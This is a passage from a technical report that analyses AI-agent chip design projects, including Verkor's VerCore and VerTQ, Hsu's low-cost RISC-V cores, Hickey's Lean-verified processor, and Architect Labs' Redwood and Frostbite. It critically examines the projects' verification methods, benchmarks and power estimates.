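Krishna and colleagues report that most of the agent's mistakes concerned timing. It sometimes treated Verilog as if it were software, which runs one line after another. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path. But the single line `y = a + b` can become a chain of 65 gates, while the two lines `t = a & b` and `y = t | c` become two gates for each bit. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too much software and too little hardware code.

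The agent also underestimated some problems and overreacted to others. Once, when the core missed its timing target, the agent began to deepen the pipeline, a major change that affects almost every module, before looking for simpler causes. Its first designs for forwarding, which hands a result straight to a waiting instruction, often made the slowest path too long. An experienced architect would have expected that, and Verkor thinks such architects will still have to guide the system.

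These mistakes wasted computing but did little lasting harm, because the timing report exposed each one. Omitting the specification's line about cycles per instruction was more dangerous, because the agent then sometimes produced a much slower processor. At 1.48 GHz, a core that takes 1.5 cycles per instruction completes 987 million instructions per second, and one that takes 2 completes 740 million. Both give correct answers and meet timing, so neither Spike nor the timing tool would flag the slower one. When the specification included the line, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked the average itself.

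### VerTQ and three other designs

Verkor rebuilt the harness and switched to models released in April 2026. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents four designs made with the new system. The largest, VerTQ, speeds up attention, the part of a language model that retrieves information from earlier text.

A language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word). To produce the next token, it compares a new query with every key, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to average the values. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory when texts are long, and the model has to read all of it for every new token. TurboQuant, a method from Google researchers, compresses the cache. VerTQ sits between the processor and its memory, shrinks the cache by a factor of 4.3, and does the comparing and averaging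 without decompressing it first.

Verkor gave the agent about a page of instructions, papers on the TurboQuant method, a software version of it, and a target FPGA and clock speed (125 MHz). In about 80 hours, the agent worked out the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, connected the simulated hardware to vLLM (a program for running language models), and placed and routed the design for the FPGA.

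Most of the debugging concerned arithmetic. The agent used 16-bit numbers where it could and 32-bit ones where it had to, so its results differed slightly from the software's. Any difference could be harmless rounding or a real fault, and the agent had to trace each one to its cause. One was a real fault. The weights come from a formula called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(score i − highest score) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

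The exponent is never above zero, so the agent had built a special unit for negative powers of e, which approximated them with a polynomial. In some cases the error was too large. The agent replaced the polynomial with one of fifth degree:

e^x ≈ 1 + x(1 + x(1/2 + x(1/6 + x(1/24 + x/120))))

For x = −1 this gives 0.3667, and the true value is 0.3679. If the series stopped at the third power, it would give 0.3333.

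The full version of the finished design has 5,129 floating-point units and eight parallel decoders. Krishna and colleagues estimate that this version needs about 1.9 million lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, but the target chip has only about 1.7 million. They give exact counts for a version with one decoder, which used 500,619 lookup tables, so the 125 MHz result is probably for that version.

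VerTQ also had little testing on long contexts, where it matters most. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the only test through all 36 layers of a real model, Qwen3-4B, covered a context of 64 tokens. People compress the KV cache because contexts run to tens of thousands of tokens, and rounding errors too small to notice over 64 tokens might add up over 32,000.

The table gives each design's cost and running time relative to VerCore. Token cost is what the model usage would cost in dollars.

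| Design | Task | Token cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Five-stage processor, by the first version of the system | 1.0 | 1.0 (12 hours) |
| Adder | Adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers on an FPGA | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Network switch | Sums numbers from four incoming packets inside an existing switch | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| AES core | Encrypts 128 bits in every clock cycle | 4 | 4 |
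| VerTQ | Compresses the KV cache and computes attention | 12 | 6.7 |

The adder is a tiny circuit, but it cost twice as much to design as a whole processor. Verkor had asked for 800 MHz, and the agent tried many combinations of tool settings to reach 896 MHz, faster than the FPGA maker's own library version. It also wrote 918,000 test cases, because floating-point numbers have many special cases. The switch was the cheapest design. The agent started from existing code and had several pages of instructions that specified almost every buffer and counter.

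Some of the credit for these designs belongs to Verkor's engineers. Krishna and colleagues write that the agent chose very different structures for the FPGA and 7 nm versions of the AES core. But the engineers had told it in its instructions that the FPGA structure would be too slow on ASAP7 and that it would have to split one part of the circuit, the S-boxes, into many pipeline stages. The agent did this well, building a 60-stage pipeline that runs at 3.2 GHz.

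Verkor also says the new system handles tasks 80 times larger than before, but doesn't explain how it measures size. If VerTQ is the example, its token cost was only twelve times as high as before. Tom's Hardware had reported that, with the first version, computing needs grow faster than a design's complexity. The two reports are hard to compare because Verkor changed both the harness and the models between versions.

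### Human review

The new system still has weaknesses. It sometimes proposes complicated RTL changes where a different setting in a layout script would do, and it can aim for too high a clock speed. When asked a simple question, such as how many floating-point units a design contained, it could also spend 20 minutes rechecking the code before giving an answer it already had.

That habit is a problem because Krishna and colleagues now find that human review is "the major bottleneck." The only remedy they know is for designers to think through the limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts. Faster agents would hardly help. If an engineer needed three weeks to review a design like VerTQ, doubling the agent's speed would shorten the total time by about 7%.

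Review takes long partly because the reviewer has to judge the tests as well as the results, and notice, for example, that 64 tokens are too few to test VerTQ. Settling the size and power limits early prevents the agent from spending 80 hours on a design that turns out to exceed them.

### Were the designs in the training data?

Some engineers objected that the language models behind VerCore had probably learned from open-source RISC-V cores. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article suggested copying and pasting a 20-year-old design instead. Krishna and colleagues call the objection "a specious point", but it has some merit for VerCore, because five-stage cores appear in textbooks and many public code collections. The paper on the first version remarks that the agent rediscovered the slowest path of the original MIPS processor from the 1980s, which may have been described in the models'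 training data.

The agent probably used what the models had learned about such processors to write a new core, though, and made its own mistakes, much as a recent graduate would. It did not paste in a finished core, which would have flushed its pipeline correctly and would not have needed repeated repairs to its forwarding.

VerTQ is harder to explain as recall of an existing design. It implements TurboQuant, which Google announced on 24 March 2026 and described only in mathematical form. Six weeks later, Verkor's team knew of no other hardware for it. Google's 2025 research paper may have been in the models' training data, but there was no known circuit to copy.

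VerTQ combines familiar parts: floating-point units, pipelines and FlashAttention, a well-documented way to compute attention in small pieces. The agent could also check its work against software that Verkor supplied. Most new chips combine known parts too, so being able to do this is useful. A stricter test would be to invent an instruction set that no public processor uses and ask the agent to design a core that runs it.

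The objection matters more for large processors than for small ones, because the RTL of the fastest commercial processors is secret and models can have learned much less about how to write it.

### Hsu's cores for $9.80

Kai-Chieh Hsu, an independent researcher in California, tested whether one person without special infrastructure could repeat Verkor's work. *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* (Hsu, 2026) describes four runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a desktop computer with a $200-a-month subscription. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly all the work, and the larger Opus 4.6 expanded one specification. For each run, Hsu wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines and then did not intervene.

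| Run | Manufacturing process | Clock speed | Minutes | Cost at public prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core that finishes each instruction in one cycle | SkyWater 130 nm | 100 MHz | 66 | $3.60 |
| Five-stage core | SkyWater 130 nm | 124 MHz | 46 | $2.59 |
| Same five-stage core | ASAP7 | 1.50 GHz | 30 | $2.70 |
| Same core with a tighter target | ASAP7 | 1.55 GHz | 12 | $0.91 |

The last run missed its target cycle time of 640 picoseconds by about 7 picoseconds. Hsu had forbidden changes to the core's RTL, and without them the core could reach 1.55 GHz.

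These cores have a slightly faster clock than VerCore, but they are simpler. They cannot multiply in hardware and lose two cycles on a taken branch instead of one. Hsu did not run CoreMark, so their speed on real programs is unknown. The agent also based its ASAP7 settings on an example RISC-V core that comes with OpenROAD.

Hsu's checks were also less thorough than Verkor's. All four designs passed 40 standard RISC-V instruction tests, both as RTL and as gates after layout. To compare the first core with Spike, the agent counted the instructions each had executed. The counts differed by exactly 4,991 in every test, which Hsu attributes to extra steps in how Spike communicates with the computer it runs on. This constant difference does not prove that the two executed the same sequence of instructions, although Hsu concludes that they did. The five-stage core then had to execute instructions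 at the same addresses and in the same order as the first core. Verkor's agent also compared register values and memory accesses, which catches more errors.

Hsu reports each run only once. In ten earlier runs, the agent made an average of 2.8 errors in the RTL and corrected enough of them to reach a clean layout every time.

The cost figure is probably a little too low. The usage log for the five-stage core contains about 2,500 tokens of output, but the core's RTL alone is 742 lines long and should take several times that many, so some of the model's output may be missing from the log. Even 100,000 unrecorded tokens per run would add only about $6 to the total at Hsu's prices.

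Verkor has never published a cost in dollars. Its paper says that the system must be able to work through "many tens of billions of tokens", and Tom's Hardware takes this as the amount VerCore used. Hsu's four runs used 25 million tokens at an average price of 39 cents per million. Most of these tokens were old text that the model reread at a discount. At that average price, 20 billion tokens would cost about $8,000, and VerTQ, at twelve times the cost, about $95,000. The token counts of the two projects, 25 million and 20 or 30 billion, differ by about three orders of magnitude, though Hsu puts the gap at about four. Part of the gap reflects different aims. Verkor's agent laid out several versions of its core and kept improving them until Verkor stopped it, while Hsu's agent stopped as soon as a core passed.

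### One person, five agents and a proof checker

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a more ambitious approach to the problem of review. Over five weeks in July and August 2026, Jason Hickey, a former Caltech professor, directed five Claude agents on consumer subscriptions. One coordinated the work, and the others handled mathematics, a compiler, the chip and the evidence. They produced a compiler for a small programming language, a program that switches between tasks, and a RISC-V processor with no human-written RTL.

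Hickey did not read the agents' proofs either. The agents wrote them in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, can check every step, so a person needs to read only the statement being proved. For an adder, the statement might be that for any two 32-bit inputs, the output equals their sum, with any carry out of the last column dropped. This takes one line, however long the proof is. Hickey also had the agents restate each result in simpler terms and prove that the restatement followed from the original.

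The proofs cover only part of the processor, so the word "verified" fits the software better. Agents generated some blocks, such as those that multiply and add numbers, directly from Lean. Equivalence checkers then compared that code with the Verilog that went into the layout tools and with the gates that came out. Agents wrote the rest as ordinary Verilog. In the design Hickey first submitted, 288 of 902 one-bit storage elements (31.9%) came from Lean. In the revised version that went to the factory, 12.9% of the logic cells came from Lean and 61.9% from the ordinary Verilog.

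Hickey kept a log of errors that the kernel or another agent caught. The entries from 7 to 20 July were numbered up to 256, with one number skipped, and no false proof entered the record. Many of the errors were outdated citations or claims that went beyond their evidence. They arose in the mathematics, before work on the chip began on 5 August, so they are not a count of bugs in the processor.

The project took more human time than "one person with agents" might suggest. Hickey worked 37 hours and 21 minutes in the last 4.9 days, or 7.7 hours a day, counting pauses of up to 20 minutes as work. An earlier count of 44 hours was too high because it included instructions one agent had typed to the others, which the log did not distinguish from Hickey's. The agents needed more direction for the chip and its software than for the mathematics. They made 24% of their changes to the chip and software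 during stretches of at least an hour without human input, compared with 43% for the mathematics.

Hickey gives no dollar cost because subscriptions do not record a price per request. The agents wrote 28 million tokens in the same 4.9 days. At the prices Hsu lists for Sonnet and Opus, that output would cost about $420 to $2,100, not counting the tokens they read.

Hickey's main conclusion is that, with AI, formal proof saves more work than it requires. The evidence for this is incomplete. He once calculated the ratio of verification effort to the rest of the work, but a second run changed it by a factor of 52 and he withdrew it the same day. He is also an expert in formal methods who worked on such systems for fifteen years, and he does not claim that others would get the same results.

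The chip is small, about 1.03 by 0.23 millimetres. It went to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many people's designs on one manufacturing run, and Hickey expects delivery in May 2027. The Lean proofs do not cover manufacturing flaws or the circuit's electrical behaviour, so those will be tested when the chip is first powered on.

### How much depends on the harness

Verkor's harness is secret, so others can only judge it by what they achieve without it. It is clearly unnecessary for a plain five-stage core. Hsu's own software was a launch script of about 40 lines and a 150-line program to add up costs. But Hsu used newer models, which may have depended less on a harness, so Verkor's may still have been useful in December 2025.

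The answer is less clear for VerTQ. Nobody has published a similar accelerator designed by an off-the-shelf coding agent, and Verkor replaced its harness and its models at the same time, so its own results do not show how much each contributed.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), from the University of Tokyo, provides the best evidence on harder designs. Itoh and Kadomoto used general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba to turn a very simple core into an out-of-order one. The new core can start up to three instructions per cycle and runs each as soon as its inputs are ready, which makes it much harder to design than VerCore. It scored 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz on a real FPGA board. VerCore's score works out at 2.2, though compiler settings affect such comparisons.

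The Tokyo core also beat NaxRiscv, a strong open-source design, by 12% on this measure. However, it uses more than twice as many lookup tables. It also runs at 130 MHz, compared with 155 MHz for NaxRiscv on a faster grade of FPGA, so its total score is about 6% lower.

People contributed more to this design than to VerCore. They set the goal at each stage, suggested out-of-order execution and approved the work. The records contain 11 messages from people to the lead agent for the last three improvements, during which the agents tried 29 versions of the RTL. A general-purpose model with an experienced person may therefore replace a specialised harness, but this would take up that person's time.

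The FPGA board made the most difference in the Tokyo set-up. A new branch predictor made an earlier version of the core faster in a short test, but over 8,000 rounds of CoreMark on the board, that version took 10% more cycles than before. The agents rejected it and later found that another predictor had become stuck from round 238 onwards, making some instructions wait unnecessarily. A full simulation would also have revealed the slowdown, but it took 3.9 hours, compared with 24.5 minutes on the board, including the time to lay out the design.

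Other parts of such a harness are becoming public. Itoh and Kadomoto describe auto-arch-tournament, a published program in which agents compete to improve a processor's CoreMark score. *CHIA* (2026) presents an open-source framework for research on agents that design hardware and software together. The language models mostly remain closed. Hsu did not use Verkor's harness but still relied on a commercial one, Anthropic's Claude Code.

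Hsu and Verkor also had Spike and a large supply of RISC-V programs for free. A company with its own instruction set or a new kind of accelerator has to write a reference model and tests before an agent can check the design. Verkor therefore expects design teams to move this work to the start of a project.

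## Architect Labs's Redwood and Frostbite

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, gave its agents two chips to design with less existing material to build on than Verkor and Hsu had. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an accelerator that runs whole language models. In November it announced Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set and an unusual way of running programs. The company estimates that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer, and that Frostbite would do 4.59 times as much as a conventional processor core. No factory has made either chip, so both figures are predictions.

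### Two architects and two weeks

Architect Labs is a new company. Its researchers came from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Intel, and had more than 80 tape-outs between them, according to StorageNewsletter's *Architect Labs Raises $24M Seed to Democratize Custom Chip Design*.

Two architects wrote a high-level specification for Redwood. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, the AI system then produced everything else in under two weeks, without human intervention. That included a performance model (a program that predicts how fast the design will run), the RTL, the testbenches and formal proofs, the firmware that controls the chip, and the kernels (small programs that carry out the steps of an AI model).

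Redwood is meant for robots, drones and other devices that must respond quickly while using little power. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), describes a grid of engines for matrix and vector arithmetic, connected by an on-chip network. Redwood also computes attention, manages the KV cache and converts numbers to shorter formats while computing, so it needs no separate processor to direct it. Verkor's VerTQ handles only attention and the KV cache.

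The tests reached over 95% coverage on every block, both for the RTL code run in simulation and for the list of situations the tests had to produce. Architect Labs used commercial tools, its own formal prover and tests on an FPGA, and says that the first RTL it loaded onto the FPGA had no faults. But a test can run a line of RTL without detecting a wrong result, and the same AI system wrote both the design and the tests. Running Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, is a more independent check because other companies made them and their correct outputs are known, though a small arithmetic error might only occasionally change a word in their output.

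When the architects change the specification, the system can regenerate the hardware, verify it again and load it onto the FPGA within 48 hours. 凤凰网 says runs on the whole chip are an exception because the design tools take longer. DAIR.AI, a training site that summarised *Redwood*, considers the 48-hour cycle the claim most worth testing. A two-day cycle would allow about 45 versions of a block in three months. Progress would then be limited by how quickly two architects can think of worthwhile changes and judge the results.

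Architect Labs also ran Qwen on Redwood to look for improvements to Redwood itself. The model found changes to the accelerator's timing and kernels and helped design the next version. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the technology they depend on. But Qwen would have made the same suggestions on any other computer. The experiment shows that a fairly small model can help tune an accelerator, and that running it on Redwood costs almost nothing. How much that matters depends on the size of the improvement, and the company's description would fit a gain of either 1% or 30%.

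### From an FPGA to a Samsung chip

The version that exists today is Redwood Nano, a low-power design that runs on an AMD Versal FPGA at 250 MHz. It generates text from models with several billion parameters, and Architect Labs demonstrated it live at the Design Automation Conference in 2026. *openTPU*, an open-source project by FeSens, is a similar accelerator developed by AI. It runs Qwen3 on an FPGA card, and anyone can inspect its code.

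The comparison with Nvidia relies on estimated performance for a chip that does not exist. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company measured a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. It then estimated how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it with an 8 nm process, the same class of process as the Jetson's. By this estimate, Redwood would have 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput and use about 47% less power. DAIR.AI's summary lists these figures under "Measured silicon numbers", although only the Jetson's were measured on a physical chip.

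Architect Labs calibrated its estimate with measurements from the FPGA. As a simplified example, suppose Redwood needs 25 million clock cycles to produce one token. At 250 MHz on the FPGA, it would produce 10 tokens per second. The same RTL needs the same number of cycles on a dedicated chip, so at 1 GHz Redwood would produce 40 tokens per second.

This calculation is too optimistic if memory can't supply the model's weights fast enough. Redwood handles one request at a time, so it has to read nearly all of the weights for every token. If the weights take up 2 GB and the memory supplies 60 GB per second, no chip can produce more than 30 tokens per second, however fast its clock. The FPGA would not show this limit, because at 10 tokens per second it needs only 20 GB per second.

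The Jetson has the same problem, so the 1.75-times lead depends on the memory that Architect Labs assumes. For example, if the Jetson used half of its memory's speed, another chip with equally fast memory could be at most twice as fast, and would have to use 87.5% of its memory's speed to be 1.75 times as fast.

Power is harder to carry over, because an FPGA uses far more energy than a dedicated chip for the same logic. Engineers therefore estimate the power of the planned chip from its gates and wires:

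power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency + leakage

Activity is how often the signals switch, and an FPGA running a real model can provide realistic values for it. Capacitance depends on the layout, and leakage is the current that flows even when nothing switches.

The two power figures must also cover the same parts. Suppose the Jetson uses 10 watts, including its memory. Redwood's estimate would then be 5.3 watts. If that estimate left out 2 watts for memory, the true figure would be 7.3 watts, and Redwood's advantage in performance per watt would fall from 3.4 to 2.4 times.

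### Programs as nets

Frostbite departs much further from existing chips. Most processors follow a list of instructions, any of which may read or change a value in shared memory. Before running two instructions at once, a processor must check that neither depends on the other. Frostbite avoids this check by using interaction nets, a model of computation that Yves Lafont introduced in 1990. XXIIVV's *interaction nets* describes them as graphs of nodes that a computer rewrites until nothing more changes.

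Each node has one main connection, called its principal port, and may have others. Two nodes can react only when their principal ports meet, and a fixed rule then replaces them with something new. Since a node has only one principal port, it can't belong to two reacting pairs at once.

Addition makes a good small example. Write 0 for zero and S for "one more than", so that SS0 means 2. Two rules are enough:

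S*x* + *y* → S(*x* + *y*)

0 + *y* → *y*

The first rule moves an S out of the first number, and the second ends the addition when nothing is left to move. Each needs to look only at the plus sign and the symbol in front of it, however large *x* and *y* are. Here is (1 + 1) + (1 + 1):

| Step | Net after the step | Pairs rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (S0 + S0) + (S0 + S0) | |
| 1 | S(0 + S0) + S(0 + S0) | 2 |
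| 2 | S(S0 + SS0) | 3 |
| 3 | SS(0 + SS0) | 1 |
| 4 | SSSS0 | 1 |

A machine that rewrites one pair at a time needs seven steps, and one that rewrites every available pair at once needs four. In step 2, the outer addition starts while both inner ones are still finishing. The order never affects the result, so the hardware needs no locks to stop one part of the calculation from disturbing another. (Practical systems store ordinary numbers in a single node and do not count in S's.)

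Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives a larger example, a search for ways to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. The search takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of rewrites that must run one after another has only 262. On average, about 12 rewrites are ready at any time. A rewrite and a processor instruction do different amounts of work, so this does not make the program 12 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

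Each value in a net also has exactly one owner. A program that uses a value twice has to copy it explicitly, which takes time and energy. But single ownership lets the value sit in a small memory next to the circuit that will use it. Conventional chips with many cores need large caches and extra traffic to give every core the same version of shared data.

Ordinary processors run interaction nets poorly because each step, called a rewrite, is so small. If a rewrite takes 5 nanoseconds and passing it to another core takes 100, sharing the work makes the program slower. A parallel program for interaction nets from McMaster University comes with a warning that its speed-up on four cores is "far from 4" for this reason. In a blog post, nilscrm also finds that languages based on interaction nets perform significantly worse on conventional hardware. A chip that performs rewrites directly and passes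 them between neighbouring circuits could avoid much of this overhead.

### 58 ideas

People at Architect Labs first chose what Frostbite should do well. They picked 25 programs of five kinds, gave the agents 10 to use for tuning, and held back the other 15 for the final test.

| Kind of program | Open for tuning | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent pieces | 3, such as matrix multiplication | 3, such as radix sort |
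| Rounds of parallel work | 2, such as a Fourier transform | 5, such as finite element analysis |
| Long chains of dependent steps | 2, such as SHA-256 hashing | 2, such as a Kalman filter |
| Branches that depend on the data | 1, reading JSON files | 2, such as LZ4 decompression |
| Recursion | 2, such as the queens puzzle | 3, such as quicksort |

The agents then read research papers and benchmarks, compared possible architectures in simple Python models and chose one. They described it in a 141-page document covering the programming model, the software that manages running programs, and the main blocks of the chip. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that many of the numbers proved physically impossible once the first RTL existed, and the team deleted the document.

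After that, groups of agents proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch*, Architect Labs had created a specification language for this model so that the agents would not have to interpret ambiguous English. The agents considered 58 ideas and kept 37.

The agents could also change more at once than most design teams can. Frostbite had no existing programs to support, so they could alter its instruction set freely, which designers of RISC-V or Arm processors cannot do. If copying values took too long, for example, an agent could invent an instruction for it, modify the compiler (the program that translates source code into instructions) to use it, add the instruction to the RTL and measure the result. The process continued through verification and layout to a GDSII file.

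Frostbite consists of small processing units called tiles, and the agents gave them a feature that nobody had asked for. An idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour, or switches itself off if no neighbour has any to spare. Taking work this way is called work stealing, and programmers have used it in software for decades. As with the policies in *Agentic Architect*, the agents seem to have put a known idea to good use in a new place.

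### What people supplied

Architect Labs writes that Frostbite had "zero architectural priors", meaning that nobody gave the agents a starting design. But the agents could draw on a library of human ideas, and Frostbite's most important idea came from it.

In *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (2015), Hassan, Mackie and Sato had already worked out how to compile nets into low-level instructions. Frostbite's programs are written in Vine, a language people developed. InfoQ described Vine in *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* (2025), more than a year and a half before Frostbite appeared.

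People were also planning a processor of the same kind. Tendrils Compute of Cambridge, England, the company behind Vine, announced $30 million in funding on 10 November 2026, eight days before Architect Labs presented Frostbite. According to the investor f4.fund, Tendrils wants to build a general-purpose computer that is based on interaction nets and scales to thousands of cores. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) notes that the four-person company had no chip or benchmark results. Architect Labs recommends an essay by Tendrils as an introduction to the subject.

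The agents therefore did not discover interaction nets or the idea that they suit hardware. The company says the agents chose this approach over others and turned it into an instruction set, a compiler and a complete layout, which Tendrils has not yet shown. It is hard to credit the choice to either the agents or people with confidence, because people selected the test programs and set what the company calls "guardrails". Programs chosen to expose parallel work in different ways already favour an architecture that is good at finding it.

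Even with these reservations, the agents had more freedom than Verkor's, which had to follow a given instruction set and pipeline.

### The 4.59-fold gain

Architect Labs compared a quad, a block of four tiles with four shared cache units, with one conventional core. Averaged over all 25 programs, the quad's performance per watt was 4.59 times the core's. On the ten programs open for tuning, the figure was 6.02, and on the 15 held out it was 3.83. The average is a geometric mean, which suits ratios, and the three numbers agree:

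(6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25) = 4.59

The figure of 3.83 is the better estimate for a new program, because the agents could not adapt the design to the held-out set. The gain there is smaller but still substantial. In *Agentic Architect*, by contrast, the improved branch predictor lost nearly all of its advantage on programs that the search had not used.

The held-out programs still resemble the others. For example, the agents tuned Frostbite on merge sort, and the final test included quicksort and radix sort. The company added five of the 15 programs later to make the set more practical. None of the 25 is a database, a web browser or an operating system, which mix many kinds of work and use far more memory.

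Architect Labs also shrank three of the programs, including the Fourier transform, to 1/64 of their size in SPLASH-2, the standard benchmark collection they came from, because the full versions ran too slowly for exploration. At 16 bytes per point, a transform of 65,536 points needs 1 MB for its data, while one 64 times smaller needs 16 KB and would fit in the smallest cache of many processors. On the full-size programs, both chips would spend more time and energy fetching data from outside the chip, and Frostbite's lead could shrink.

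The company also reports 8.77 times the performance per unit of area. A quad measures 0.792 square millimetres and the reference core 0.895. If both ratios come from the same runs, they reveal the speed and power separately:

performance = 8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895 = 7.8 times the core's

power = 7.8 / 4.59 = 1.7 times the core's

The quad would thus do nearly eight times the work for less than twice the power. Comparing the four tiles with four conventional cores instead of one would not remove the efficiency gap, since four cores also use about four times the power.

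### Superscalar and in-order

The reference core is a dual-issue, in-order design, according to Faisal. That fits both Architect Labs's description of it as a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU" and the headline of *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026), which calls it an in-order core.

A superscalar core can start more than one instruction per clock cycle, and a dual-issue core can start two. An in-order core starts instructions in the order the program lists them. Arm's Cortex-A53 is both superscalar and in-order, according to *Multi-Issue and Modern Superscalar CPUs*, lecture slides from ShanghaiTech University. Unlike an in-order core, an out-of-order core can start later instructions while an earlier one waits. All fast server and laptop processors are out-of-order.

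The difference can be large. Suppose a program loads a number from memory, which takes 100 cycles, adds one to it, and then runs 200 instructions that do not need the result. An in-order core stops at the addition until the number arrives, then runs the rest at two per cycle and finishes after about 200 cycles. An out-of-order core can run the 200 instructions during the wait and finish after about 100.

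Architect Labs's description is accurate but can easily mislead. TechSpot points out that the core Frostbite outperforms in speed is a modest one, much like those that phones use for background tasks. A server core would be much faster.

A small in-order core is fairly hard to beat on performance per watt, though. Out-of-order cores spend a lot of energy keeping track of waiting instructions, and phone makers include in-order cores because they do light work efficiently. Compared with a server core, Frostbite would probably have a smaller advantage in speed and might have a larger one in efficiency.

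The choice of baseline also weakens the company's explanation of the gain. Architect Labs argues that conventional processors waste area and power on out-of-order machinery and on keeping the caches of many cores consistent. The baseline was an in-order core running alone, so it had neither overhead. Most of Frostbite's efficiency gain in this comparison therefore came from something else, perhaps its small local memories or the many rewrites it can perform at once. Comparing Frostbite with a multicore server processor would test the argument directly.

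Architect Labs says it cannot name the core for legal reasons, a problem similar to the one Google had with the commercial placers it compared with AlphaChip. Without the name, nobody else can run the 25 programs on the core and check whether Architect Labs used a good compiler and sensible settings.

### From estimates to silicon

Architect Labs expects that comparing its figures properly with real chips will take several tape-outs. One early estimate has already proved far too high. After synthesis on a 7 nm process, but before routing, Frostbite's estimated clock speed was 800 MHz. The finished layout reached only 500 MHz, a drop of 37.5%.

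Such a drop reduces performance per area by the same proportion. A figure of 8.77 calculated at 800 MHz, for example, would become 5.5 at 500 MHz. Performance per watt changes less, because a slower clock also reduces power. Redwood's clock speed could also drop if the projection comes from an early stage of the design.

Manufacturing adds further differences. Transistors vary from chip to chip and within each chip, and they behave differently when hot. If a chip misses its target speed, engineers can raise the voltage, but switching power rises with the square of the voltage. A 10% increase in voltage raises switching power by 21%, which would cut Frostbite's advantage on the held-out programs from 3.83 to about 3.2 times. The supply voltage inside the chip can also sag when many tiles become active at once. A fault that simulation missed may force the company to disable a feature or pay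 for a respin.

TechSpot reports that all the power figures come from models. If the models underestimate wiring power by the same proportion on both sides of the comparison, the errors cancel and the ratio stays the same. Errors are less likely to cancel for Redwood, because its comparison sets an estimate for one chip against a measurement of another.

Redwood would have to use 3.4 times its predicted power at the predicted speed to lose its entire lead, and Frostbite would have to use 3.8 times its predicted power on the held-out programs. Careful power analysis of a finished layout should not be off by that much. An omitted component, memory that is too slow, or an unrepresentative set of programs is more likely to change the result than an error in the physical modeling.

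### Running existing software

Frostbite can't run programs compiled for x86 or Arm, the two instruction sets that nearly all computers and phones use. For now, its programs have to be written in Vine, a language that resembles Rust. *The Vine Programming Language*, by Vine's developers, describes the language as experimental.

A company with a large C++ program could rewrite it in Vine. Coding agents might do much of the work, and the existing tests would help check the result, but rewriting a mature program can easily introduce new faults. Translating C++ automatically would be more convenient but is much harder. Two distant parts of a C++ program may refer to the same place in memory, so a compiler often cannot tell whether they depend on each other. If it assumes that they do, the program loses most of its parallelism. Out-of-order processors solve this same problem while a program runs.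 The title of Nexithon Technologies' article on Tendrils calls the compiler "the hard part".

Frostbite could also emulate an Arm processor, carrying out each Arm instruction through many rewrites. Nearly everything would then run, but probably too slowly to keep the gain in efficiency.

A more realistic first use is beside an ordinary processor that runs the operating system and hands over suitable tasks, much as computers use graphics processors today. If such tasks account for 60% of a computer's processor energy and Frostbite does them 3.83 times as efficiently, the total falls to

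0.4 + 0.6 / 3.83 = 0.56

of what it was, which is a 1.8-fold gain overall, before counting the energy needed to move data between the two chips.

AI companies have a reason to want better general-purpose processors. When an agent runs code or searches files, a general-purpose processor usually does the work while the accelerator waits. Nexithon Technologies cites a 2025 paper in which such tool calls took up to 90.6% of the total response time. But most of the tools are existing programs, such as Python, compilers and web browsers, which Frostbite cannot run yet.

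### Reactions

Sunil Shenoy, a former senior vice-president at Intel, is the most enthusiastic engineer in the published accounts. In the Redwood announcement, he recalls that forty years ago a chip needed only one or two engineers, and he calls Redwood a real paradigm shift. Architect Labs published his remarks itself, so they are more an endorsement than an independent assessment.

Outside analysts and journalists have been more cautious. Peddie writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that Redwood "remains a prototype and a projection", but still finds it a useful look at how companies might design hardware and software together. DAIR.AI advises readers to examine how Architect Labs measured coverage before accepting its main claim. TechSpot and Faisal both point out that the reference core is modest and that no chip has been manufactured.

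Architect Labs plans to put Frostbite on an FPGA that anyone can use to run programs. Engineers could then choose their own tests, count the clock cycles and compare the counts with those of a named processor. They would still have to rely on the company's models for power estimates.

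## OpenAI and Google using AI on their own chips

Unlike Redwood and Frostbite, OpenAI's Jalapeño has been manufactured. It is a full-size accelerator for language models, and OpenAI has tested it in the laboratory. OpenAI's models redesigned some of the chip's arithmetic circuits, and in 2026 they did similar work on AMD's processors. Google's AlphaEvolve had already made a smaller change to a circuit in a TPU. In all these cases, engineers designed the chip and AI improved parts of it. OpenAI and Google also run their own models on this hardware, so even a saving of a few percent is worth a lot to them.

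### Nine months, or sixteen

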